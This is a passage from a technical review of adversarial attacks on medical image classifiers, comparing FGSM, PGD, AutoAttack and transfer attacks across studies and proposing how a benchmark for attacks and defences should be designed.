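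At the small budget, Square Attack is clearly the weakest, as expected for a method that doesn't use gradients. PGD is the strongest on ResNet and the ViT, while AutoAttack and FAB are the strongest on BiT.

In the right half of the table, no success rate is above 65%, and three different attacks on BiT reach exactly 58%. These rates are surprisingly low, because ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is about 25 grey levels, and a working attack of that size should fool an undefended model on nearly every tile. This is probably because AutoAttack's public code skips images that the model already misclassifies. If BiT classified 58% of the tiles correctly before the attacks, all three attacks fooled it on every one of those tiles. The study counts an attack as successful when the model's prediction changes, so FGSM and PGD could score higher by also changing some predictions that were already wrong.

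This would undermine PGD's first place on ResNet, where it leads AutoAttack by only seven tiles. It doesn't undermine the result on BiT, because FAB succeeded on 49 more tiles than PGD (254 against 205) even though the counting favours PGD. So PGD missed many errors that FAB, a minimum-norm attack, found within the same budget.

A fair comparison would also give each attack the same number of passes through the model. The article reports running times instead of step counts. On ResNet, PGD took 2.5 seconds per tile and FGSM took 0.08, which suggests that PGD used around 30 steps. The sixth attack, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from the image and has its own strength scale, from 20 to 60, so the table excludes its results. Its success on ResNet fell from 68.67% to 55.78% as the strength setting rose, which would be a warning sign in any attack where a higher setting allows every change that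 a lower one does.

### Skin photographs with part of AutoAttack (2025)

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* adds newer network designs and a stronger attack. The researchers trained five networks on 2,637 skin photographs and tested them on 660, all labeled benign or malignant. They set ε = 4/255 and gave PGD 20 steps of 2/255. They describe all four parts of AutoAttack and call it the gold standard, but their list of settings includes only two, APGD-CE and Square Attack. Leaving out the DLR loss would make sense with only two classes, but the results are still for a reduced suite, not standard AutoAttack.

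| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD-CE and Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 88.94% | 65.00% | 0.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 89.55% | 47.88% | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| DenseNet-121 | Adversarial | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 85.15% | 55.91% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
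| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ordinary | 88.03% | 56.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Adversarial | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 87.73% | 61.67% | 15.15% | 12.73% |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

In every row the suite is at least as strong as PGD, and PGD is stronger than FGSM. But several rows can't be right. The adversarially trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, EfficientNet-B2 by 34 points. An attack that raises the loss on the correct answer should not make a model this much more accurate. The clean results also look suspect, since EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.52%, and a model that always answered "benign" would score about 55% on data with this mix of classes.

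One possible cause is that the software measured clean and attacked accuracy with the normalisation layers in different modes. These layers behave differently in training and testing in four of the networks, but not in ConvNeXt, whose results show no such anomaly. This is a guess, and checking it would require the code.

The results for the ordinary models and both ConvNeXt models are more credible. PGD and the suite both left accuracy below 1% on four of the ordinary models, so only the ConvNeXt results show a difference between them. The suite fooled the ordinary ConvNeXt on 16 more images than PGD did, and the hardened one on 32 more. This agrees with AttackBench, where APGD also beat PGD, but the paper doesn't report how much APGD-CE and Square Attack each contributed. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

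### Small models and untrained ones (2026)

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested fewer attacks on more data. They trained each of their four small networks with five random seeds on all seven MedMNIST sets. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and averaged each attack's results over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Scores were lower under PGD than under FGSM in 27 of the 28 combinations of network and data set, and tied in the other. The largest difference was on pneumonia X-rays, where the TransMIL network scored 0.301 under FGSM and 0.242 under PGD.

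The choice of attack also changed which network looked most robust. ABMIL, the simplest of the four, had the worst average rank under FGSM and the best under PGD. ABMIL's scores were at most 0.008 lower under PGD than under FGSM, so ten attack steps did little more damage than one. Averaging over budgets hides where the attacks differ most, and the two researchers caution that FGSM and short PGD runs are not a comprehensive test.

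Curl and colleagues ran more gradient attacks than any other recent study, but on networks that had never been trained on medical images, which inflates the success rates. In their white-box tests, five iterative attacks each succeeded on at least 97.7% of images, an attack that combines the gradients of several networks on 93.4%, and FGSM on 91.5%. This is the usual ranking. The iterative attacks all took ten steps, but VMI-FGSM needed roughly 20 times as much computation per step because it sampled 20 neighbouring images each time to steady its gradient. It showed no visible advantage, but success rates this close to 100% left little room for one.

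In the most recent comparison, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM, PGD and C&W with their own method, which reconstructs the X-ray with an image generator and steers the generator through its text prompt. They report that their method did the most damage, reducing the AUC to between 0.39 and 0.56 in a two-class test for atelectasis. However, their method doesn't limit the change to each pixel, so the attacks did not share a threat model. PGD left an AUC below 0.1 on every undefended network that Rao and colleagues tested at their very large budget. If PGD left an AUC above 0.39 here, a tight budget is a more likely explanation than a weak search. Pal and colleagues also kept only their method's successful images for further evaluation.

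### FGSM against iterative attacks

The most consistent finding in these studies is that PGD beats FGSM. The next table counts the white-box comparisons between the two in the studies that report separate results for each model, with Ma and colleagues at 1/255:

| Study | Comparisons | PGD stronger | Tie | FGSM stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rao and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
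| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero | 28 | 27 | 1 | 0 |

Many of the 72 comparisons share images or models, so they aren't independent, and some of the skin results are faulty. But the pattern holds across X-rays, retinas, skin and small CT slices, and it agrees with the results of Rodriguez and colleagues and with AttackBench.

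Five of the six exceptions come from one network, BiT, on tissue slides. On the ordinary version of BiT, FGSM led PGD by one, eight and two tiles out of 450 at the three small budgets, so those leads may well be chance. Very small budgets may also favour FGSM, because the gradient can change little between the original image and the edge of the budget, so further steps have less to correct. But that can't be the whole explanation, because PGD beat FGSM by almost 16 points on two-class X-rays at a similar nominal budget of 0.3/255 (about 0.0012). Together with FAB's large lead on BiT, the exceptions suggest that PGD was poorly configured for that network. The same problem is clearer in Fime and colleagues' experiments, where FGSM beat a version of PGD whose steps were too short to use its full budget.

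### PGD, BIM and Carlini–Wagner

The medical results don't support a general ranking of the iterative attacks. PGD, BIM and C&W nearly always succeeded at the budgets most teams chose, so their success rates were too similar to rank them. Ma and colleagues found some differences when they lowered the budget to 0.3/255, but they used different step sizes for BIM and PGD, and their C&W was nearly the same attack as PGD on two classes. None of these studies reports the size of each successful change for both PGD and the original ℓ2 version of C&W.

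DAA outperformed ordinary PGD on undefended X-ray models, as did FAB on BiT and APGD-CE with Square Attack on ConvNeXt. Each result comes from a single study, and DAA's lead disappeared in the same paper's test on a hardened model. These experiments support the survey's impression that PGD usually does the most damage when the comparison is with FGSM, but they give no good reason to rank PGD above BIM, C&W or the newer attacks.

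## Does the ranking change when the attacker knows less or alters the image differently?

In white-box tests on medical images, PGD did more damage than FGSM in 59 of 72 comparisons. In transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on a substitute model, FGSM is often the stronger of the two. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues published 48 such comparisons at equal budgets with their study *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, a 2020 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2021. FGSM was stronger in 37 of them and PGD in 8, and the other 3 were ties. (One of the FGSM values is a misprint, but the percentage printed beside it also favours FGSM.)

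### Why an attack can lose its lead on another model

The two-pixel classifier shows one reason. Let the model with weights (3, −4) be the substitute, and let the real target have weights (3, −2). The image (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.7 on the substitute and 1.1 on the target, so both label it "diseased". An ideal minimum-norm attack stops at (0.4, 0.3), on the substitute's decision boundary, where the target still scores 0.6. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 goes on to (0.25, 0.45), which scores −1.05 on the substitute and −0.15 on the target, so it fools both. Stopping early earns an attack a high place in a white-box ranking by smallest change, but here it makes the attack fail. (C&W has a partial remedy in its margin κ, which pushes the image further past the boundary.)

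An attack can also fit the substitute too closely. Each further step of PGD adapts to the curvature of the substitute's loss, which may differ from that of the target's loss. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which is more likely to be similar in two models trained for the same task.

Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, measured what share of an attack's errors transfer from one model to another. They trained models jointly for three simulated hospitals and let each hospital in turn attack the other two. The share that transferred was 84.8% for FGSM and 83.7% for PGD on one kind of brain tumour, 82.3% and 74.9% on another, and 90.7% and 79.9% on tissue images. An attack with a higher share can still cause fewer errors. If FGSM fooled the substitute model on 50 images and 90% of those errors transferred,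 the target would make 45 errors. If PGD fooled it on 90 images and 80% transferred, the target would make 72. Doubling PGD's steps from 20 to 40 still raised its average success on tissue images from 61% to 82%. The hospitals' models shared an architecture and most of their training, so a perturbation that worked on one was more likely to work on another.

### What a benchmark must fix

For transfer attacks, the organisers must supply the substitute models and publish their architecture, training images and pretraining. If each team trained its own substitute, the ranking would partly measure who guessed the target best. The organisers must also set the budgets in advance and compare success rates at those budgets. AttackBench's search for the smallest successful change won't work here, because an attacker can't learn that an attempt has failed without querying the target. The earlier sanity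 check that accuracy shouldn't rise as the budget grows doesn't apply either. Under a transfer attack it can rise, because the attacker can't see that a smaller change worked better.

For query-based attacks, the main setting is the number of queries per image, including failed attempts. The model's output also matters, since an attack that follows small changes in probability can't run if the model returns only a diagnosis. A fair table would give success rates after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, because an attack that starts slowly may succeed more often than the others given enough queries. The table should also include attacks that begin on a substitute model and then use queries to refine the result.

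### FGSM and PGD on two networks

Bortsova and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot query the target. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 for three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, labelling chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small tissue images. They ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.01 and tested perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels out of 255.

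The table shows the AUC of an Inception-v3 target when all models started from random weights. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Images | Substitute | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.06 | PGD, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Inception-v3 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Retina | DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Chest X-ray | Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
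| Chest X-ray | DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Tissue | Inception-v3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Tissue | DenseNet-121 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With DenseNet-121 targets included, there are 12 pairs. At 0.01, FGSM was stronger in 11 and tied in the other. At 0.06, PGD was stronger in five of the six pairs with a shared architecture, but in only two of the six with different architectures.

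The tissue results are the clearest sign that PGD can fit its substitute too closely. With PGD images made using a DenseNet-121 substitute, raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.06 lowered the AUC of a separately trained DenseNet-121 from 0.34 to 0.06, but Inception-v3's AUC stayed at 0.75.

FGSM's lead at the smallest budget may simply come from PGD's step size. With ε = 0.01 and steps of 0.01, a pixel at the edge of the budget can jump back to its original value and end there, so PGD leaves part of its budget unused. Some of FGSM's effect also came from degrading the image, regardless of the noise's pattern. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of noise but destroys its pattern. On retinal images at ε = 0.06, the shuffled FGSM noise still lowered the average AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, while shuffled PGD noise lowered it only to 0.84.

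### Pretraining and patients in common

For the rest of their experiments, Bortsova and colleagues used ε = 0.02, the largest budget that still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image. They then varied what the two models had in common. These are AUCs averaged over FGSM, PGD and both networks:

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
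| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, only target pretrained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, both random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pretraining on ImageNet improved the clean AUC most on retinal images, where it also made attacks between pretrained models far more damaging. An AUC of 0.00 means that almost every diseased image scored below every healthy one. On tissue images, pretraining did not improve performance on clean images and made attacks transfer less well. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that gain more from pretraining keep more of their ImageNet features and so resemble other pretrained networks more closely. Three tasks are too few to establish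 this, but the results are consistent with it.

Pretraining also changed which attack was stronger on retinal images. FGSM beat PGD in all four pairs of randomly initialized models, but PGD led in three of the pretrained pairs and the two attacks tied at zero in the fourth. On chest X-rays, FGSM led whether or not the models were pretrained.

Training data mattered about as much as architecture in some cases. When a substitute with the same architecture as the target was trained on an equally large set of different patients, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinas, from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies of transfer used the same images to train both models, so those studies probably overstated the danger to a hospital that trains on private data.

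In another test, the attacks barely lowered the AUC of target models trained from random weights on only a tenth of the training images. On retinal images, the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but the models performed poorly even before the attack, so the small drop is little evidence of robustness. On tissue images, it fell from 0.81 to 0.78, so those models withstood the attacks.

A benchmark could cover this range with three substitutes per target. The first would share the target's architecture, pretraining and patients. The second would differ only in architecture, and the third in all three. Averaging their results would hide the cases where FGSM and PGD swap ranks, so each substitute needs its own column.

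### Is the success rate enough?

Curl and colleagues argue that success rate alone is a misleading measure of transfer attacks. They base this on 3,500 combinations of data set, budget, attack, substitute and target. The substitute and target always came from the same family, either convolutional networks or vision transformers. When they were different models, the six attacks that use one substitute succeeded on 80.5–81.4% of images, and the ensemble attack succeeded on 92.3%. Transfer succeeded 91.1–93.4% of the time for every pair of vision transformers. Among the convolutional networks, ResNet-50 was the hardest target (72.0–73.5%) and Inception-v3 the easiest (81.2–82.4%).

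The networks' lack of medical training probably explains the near tie between the six attacks. A model that guesses among five, seven or nine equally common classes is wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time even without an attack. On CheXpert, attacks on the vision transformers had a 100% success rate in both white-box and transfer tests, but a model that was always wrong would also produce that rate.

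The ensemble's lead is doubtful for a different reason. As the paper describes it, the attack combines gradients from all the models in a family, which would include the target. Using the target's gradients would mean this isn't a transfer attack, and would explain why its rate was barely lower than the 93.4% in the white-box test. A proper test would compute the image change on three of the four convolutional networks and try it on the fourth. It would also give the single-substitute attacks three times as many steps, since each ensemble step needs a pass through three models.

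Their general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. At a fixed budget, two attacks can fool the target equally often while one alters the image much more visibly. Curl and colleagues plan to combine success, image quality and size into one score, but the choice of weights could change which attack ranks first. Reporting success and visible change side by side avoids having to choose weights.

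### Does an attack on the lesion do better?

Some attacks on medical images change only part of the picture. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one network to outline the lesion and a second, the generator, to produce a perturbation inside the outline. They train the generator to raise the substitute's loss, disturb the features the substitute relies on, and preserve the fine texture of the skin or retina. They expected the perturbations to transfer well because different models tend to rely on similar features.

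They compared LatAtk with six other attacks on HAM10000 skin images and on APTOS 2019, a set of 3,662 retinal photographs, and concluded that its success rates are generally 20–40% higher. In their own tables, LatAtk comes first in 37 of 64 combinations of substitute and target:

| Task | Combinations | LatAtk first |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 16 | 16 |
| Retina, five grades | 16 | 5 |
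| Skin, two classes | 16 | 9 |
| Retina, two classes | 16 | 7 |

So the claim of superiority rests largely on one task. The results on retinas may be weaker because the only segmentation network the paper describes was trained on skin lesions.

Even the clean sweep on seven-class skin images is hard to accept, because the attacks do not seem to have run on the same images. All the percentages for FGSM, PGD and SMIA (an earlier attack designed for medical images) correspond to whole numbers of images out of 192, such as 35 out of 192 for FGSM's 18.23%. The C&W percentages don't fit 192, but they all fit 1,504. With batches of 32, full batches would cover 192 of the 194 validation images and 1,504 of the 1,512 test images. LatAtk's column has values of both kinds. If this reading is right, the table repeats DeepSec's fault of testing different attacks on different images.

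The other controls fail too. The paper gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. PGD took 40 steps and C&W took 50, but MI-FGSM and SMIA took only 10. The success rate counts only images that the substitute classified correctly before the attack, but it doesn't check whether the target did, although the targets misclassify between 9% and 18% of clean images. On the two-class skin task, VMI-FGSM's success rate against each target is identical to two decimal places whichever substitute produced the images. Against ResNet-50, for example, it is 27.61% with each of the other three networks. Such matches are very unlikely if the perturbations came from different models.

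Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that the trained generator needs only one pass per image, but training it also takes computation. If it trained for 50 rounds on all 10,015 skin images, it used about a million forward and backward passes through the substitute. That is about 660 passes for each of the 1,512 test images, compared with 80 for PGD. With a million test images, it would be about one pass each. A benchmark should therefore report the passes used in preparation separately from the passes per image.

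LatAtk has one disadvantage, which is that it may alter fewer pixels. If the lesion fills a quarter of the picture, the largest possible change has half the ℓ2 size of a full-image change with the same ε. The fairest test of whether aiming at the lesion helps would give PGD the same outline and the same number of passes. Li and colleagues found that LatAtk succeeded more often with the outline than without it. This can happen in a transfer test if the outline keeps the perturbation from fitting the substitute model too closely. It would be impossible in a white-box test with a perfect search, because an attack on the full image can make every change that the outline allows.

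### Changes that an ℓ∞ budget describes badly

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once from a collection of images and can then add to any image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) studied such patterns in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. Attacking a new patient's image takes no further gradients, queries or computation. Someone who tampered with a scanner's software could apply the pattern to every scan.

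An ℓ∞ budget can limit a universal perturbation (one pattern added to every image), but ranking it against PGD would be unfair. An ideal attack that fits each image separately can always do at least as well, because the universal pattern is one of its options. The universal attack would therefore rank near the bottom for solving a harder problem. Its results need a separate table that states how many images were used to build the pattern, and the test images need to come from patients who weren't used to build it.

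One-pixel attacks would exceed any ℓ∞ budget normally used in medical studies, while FGSM would rank last by ℓ0 because it alters almost every pixel.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes the usual search for a one-pixel change that fools the model. A 224 by 224 colour image allows about 842 billion such changes, so the program starts with 100 random candidates, each a position and a colour. Each round, it builds 100 new candidates by adding half the difference between two old ones to a third, then keeps the better of each old and new pair. It stops when enough candidates fool the model, or after 100 rounds. For X-rays with several findings, it rates a candidate by how far it moves the model's scores as a whole from the correct labels. The search uses only the model's outputs and can need about 10,100 queries per image, twice as many as Square Attack makes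 in AutoAttack.

The study reports that pixel attacks could make a model misread most of its medical images. In 2018, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that changing a single pixel had no effect on their chest X-ray models. Determining the attack's strength from such results would require the same models, query limit and resolution. One pixel is 1 of 784 in a 28×28 image and 1 of 50,176 in a 224×224 image, so the same ℓ0 budget allows a much larger share of the smaller image to change.

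A third group of attacks imitates faults in the scanner. A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image, such as a chest X-ray that is slightly too light on one side. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, made the shape of such a field the thing that the attacker optimises. The altered image is

x′ = x · b

where b is a field that varies smoothly around 1. If b is 1.1 at some point, a pixel with a grey level of 200 rises by 20 and a pixel with a grey level of 20 rises by 2. A budget of 8/255 would forbid the first change, although a radiologist might take the result for ordinary uneven exposure. The natural limits for this attack are how far b may depart from 1 and how quickly it may vary, and neither converts into an ε.

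### Matching attacks by visible change

A benchmark could set each attack to a strength at which its changes are equally visible, instead of giving all attacks the same ε. Data from Bortsova and colleagues show that this could alter a ranking. At the same ε, PGD images had a higher SSIM than FGSM images, meaning they looked more like the originals. Bortsova and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking the size of the change into account, but their formula for PGD has no term that rewards a smaller change. More likely, PGD changed many pixels by less than ε.

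The next table compares AUCs on retinal images, first with PGD at the same ε as FGSM and then with PGD at the larger ε that gives the same SSIM as FGSM.

| Substitute and target | FGSM | PGD, same ε | PGD, same SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Inception-v3 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

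FGSM is stronger in every row at equal ε, while PGD is stronger in every row at equal SSIM, sometimes only slightly. The SSIM was 0.85 in the first two rows and 0.92 in the others. On chest X-rays at an SSIM of 0.89, PGD was stronger in three of the four pairs. So FGSM's advantage in transfer depends partly on giving both attacks the same ε budget without accounting for how much of it each one uses.

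SSIM is still a poor common scale for attacks as different as one altered pixel and a brightness gradient. Bortsova and colleagues note that nobody has established the SSIM value at which a change becomes visible. They judged visibility themselves and found perturbations at ε = 0.02 noticeable on X-rays but almost invisible on retinal and tissue images. They recommend a blinded study with medical experts. For a benchmark, experts could view each kind of attack at several strengths to find the level at which they start to notice it. The organisers would then compare success rates at those levels, separately for each image type.

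### One overall ranking or several?

There are good arguments for a single ranking. A hospital engineer may have time to run only one or two attacks and needs to know which to choose. With many separate tables, inventors are also more likely to find one where their attack comes first, as LatAtk did on seven-class skin images. A simple list may also have more influence than a table that few people can interpret.

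The overall ranking depends on how many tables of each kind it includes. Suppose PGD ranks first and FGSM second in a white-box table, and they swap places in each of three transfer tables. FGSM then wins with an average rank of 1.25, against 1.75 for PGD. If the organisers use only one transfer table, the two tie, even though the attacks themselves haven't changed. Like DeepSec's average over norms, the average rank describes an attacker who picks a threat model at random.

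The white-box table suits a developer looking for the limit of a model's robustness, while the transfer and query tables suit a company or hospital concerned with the most likely attacks.

Separate rankings are therefore better, provided that the organisers choose one main table for each threat model before they see the results. An engineer with little time could then run the top-ranked attack from each main table that matches a plausible attacker.

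## How can the same benchmark test defences and detectors?

A ranking of attacks compares their results separately, but a test of a defence has to combine them, because a dishonest doctor or insurer needs only one attack that works. As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If a hardened model classifies 60 of 100 X-rays correctly under one attack and 58 under another, but only 45 correctly whichever attack is used, its measured robust accuracy is 45%.

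Testing defences takes no new runs for models already in the zoo, since AttackBench's combined best attack already gives the result at every budget. However, slow attacks such as Square Attack should run to the end instead of stopping at the limit of 2,000 passes per image. That limit keeps comparisons between attacks fair, but a test of a defence should find as many errors as possible.

### Upper and lower bounds

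*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Attacks give an upper bound. Each successful attack proves that an image isn't robust, but a failed one doesn't prove that the image is robust, since a better attack may succeed. Certified methods give a lower bound, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no allowed change can alter the answer.

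The proof for the two-pixel classifier is short. With ε = 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.35, so the image is certainly robust. A proof for a deep network usually has to allow for the worst case at every layer, and these allowances add up. Croce and colleagues note that certified bounds often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification, and they leave these bounds out of their benchmark. If a certificate covered 20 of the 100 X-rays above, the true robust accuracy would be between 20% and 45%.

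Upper bounds alone can't show that one defence is better than another. If attacks reduce accuracy to 45% under defence A and 40% under defence B, a new attack may later cut A to 30% and leave B unchanged. Showing that A is better requires a lower bound for A that exceeds the upper bound for B, so a medical benchmark should report certified lower bounds wherever they exist.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public ranking of hardened models for everyday photographs, and Dong and colleagues recommend it as the template for a medical benchmark. It fixes the threat models in advance, limiting perturbations to ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR images, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. AutoAttack applies four attacks in sequence, each only to the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Each entry needs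 a public paper and normally the trained model.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose answers have zero gradient with respect to the pixels;
- models with random components;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before they answer.

They argue that such designs without a certificate often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They plan to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for these models.

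In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models in RobustBench's four rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, including 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. The best of those 98 was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack. In the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, the corresponding figures for the top model were 92.23% and 66.56%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's count date from 2024, and none of the data sets is medical.

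RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, but doesn't show how much the defence lowered clean accuracy. Bunzel therefore looked up the clean accuracy of ordinary models with the same architecture. Where he found an exact match, the hardened models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These averages are rough because he took the ordinary accuracies from other people's publications, with different training methods, and some of his figure captions contradict his tables. A medical model zoo that pairs each ordinary network with a hardened version would let researchers measure the loss directly.

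### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

RobustBench's restrictions guard against gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow but leaves the model's errors in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew attention to the problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, which Croce and colleagues cite.

Suppose the owner of the two-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.02. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The test records the attack as a failure at every budget. Yet the image (0.38, 0.32), which FGSM finds on the original classifier with a budget of 0.12, still scores −0.14, because both values are multiples of 0.02 and rounding doesn't change them.

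Software that converts a CT window to 256 grey levels also rounds the pixel values. A benchmark that treats this preprocessing as part of the attacked system would therefore get zero gradients from the rounding step and accidentally overrate every model's robustness. To prevent this, the benchmark's wrapper must use a smooth approximation of rounding when it passes gradients back.

Randomness also hides errors. If a model adds fresh noise each time it reads a scan, the gradient from one pass is a poor guide to the next, and it becomes unclear what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the model misreads an altered scan 30% of the time. In a test with one attempt, the scan has a 70% chance of counting as robust, but an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

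Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026) use a defence of this type in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*. Their Robust-MAIL network combines several kinds of medical image and adds random filters and noise to its layers. During training, their algorithm draws one set of random filters to compute the attack and another to process the attacked image. They report that the network and its undefended version outperform earlier methods on 20 public data sets, by up to 9.34%. The paper's opening comparison of robustness uses PGD.

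Robust-MAIL would not qualify for RobustBench because its outputs are partly random. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, so this doesn't show that the defence is weak. But because of the randomness, withstanding ordinary PGD is only weak evidence that the defence is robust. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws, although Croce and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. Each step also takes more computation. With 20 draws per step, 2,000 passes allow 50 steps instead of 1,000.

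One sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues found such a case in their own benchmark. The model's developers had claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients and ran after the white-box attacks. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of once, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which would be three or more images in a medical test set of 1,000.

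### A fixed test or an adaptive one?

A fixed list of attacks makes results comparable because every defence faces the same test. Anyone can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on how hard developers tried to break their own defence. But developers also know the list, so they can keep adjusting a defence until those attacks fail. The score then measures only how well the defence resists the listed attacks.

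An adaptive attack, which its designer tailors to one defence, gives a more valid result but is much harder to standardise because, as DeepSec's owner pointed out, it depends on the designer's skill. Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr and others defeated many recent defences with new adaptive attacks, even though the defences' inventors had already tried to test them adaptively. An earlier site, RobustML, ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers to submit adaptive evaluations, but too few did.

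RobustBench combines the two approaches by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that anyone has found by any method. A medical benchmark could go further and require every entry to include an adaptive attack, with its code and the altered images. To check these results for a deterministic model, whoever produced them, the organisers only have to confirm that each altered image lies within the budget and run it through the model once. If the altered image causes an error, the model isn't robust on the original image, and no later result can reverse that.

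The second column is also biased, because well-known defences attract more attempts to break them. A neglected defence may keep a high score only because nobody has attacked it. The table should therefore state how many independent teams have attacked each entry.

### Adversarial training on retinas and skin

Dong and colleagues ran the largest comparison of medical defences, testing six training methods. NAT is ordinary training, and PGD-AT is adversarial training with PGD images. The other four are variants of adversarial training. TRADES also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the clean and attacked image, MART gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong, HAT adds helper images to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images, and MPAdvT was designed for medical images. The data included 1,200 retinal photographs from the Messidor collection and 2,750 skin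 photographs from the ISIC 2017 challenge.

They attacked the models with FGSM, 20 steps of PGD, C&W, an attack for medical images called SMA, Square Attack and AutoAttack. These are their accuracies for ResNet-18 on the two-class skin task, with AutoAttack at four budgets:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 64.9% | 36.9% | 22.1% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
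| PGD-AT | 61.2% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.3% | 58.0% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| MART | 61.1% | 58.9% | 56.4% | 49.7% | 32.3% |
| MPAdvT | 61.2% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% | 35.7% |
| HAT | 68.6% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 22.3% |

Every variant helps a great deal, but the best one depends on the perturbation budget. HAT performs best at the two smaller budgets, MART at 4/255 and MPAdvT at 8/255. Defences, like attacks, should therefore be compared across the whole range of budgets.

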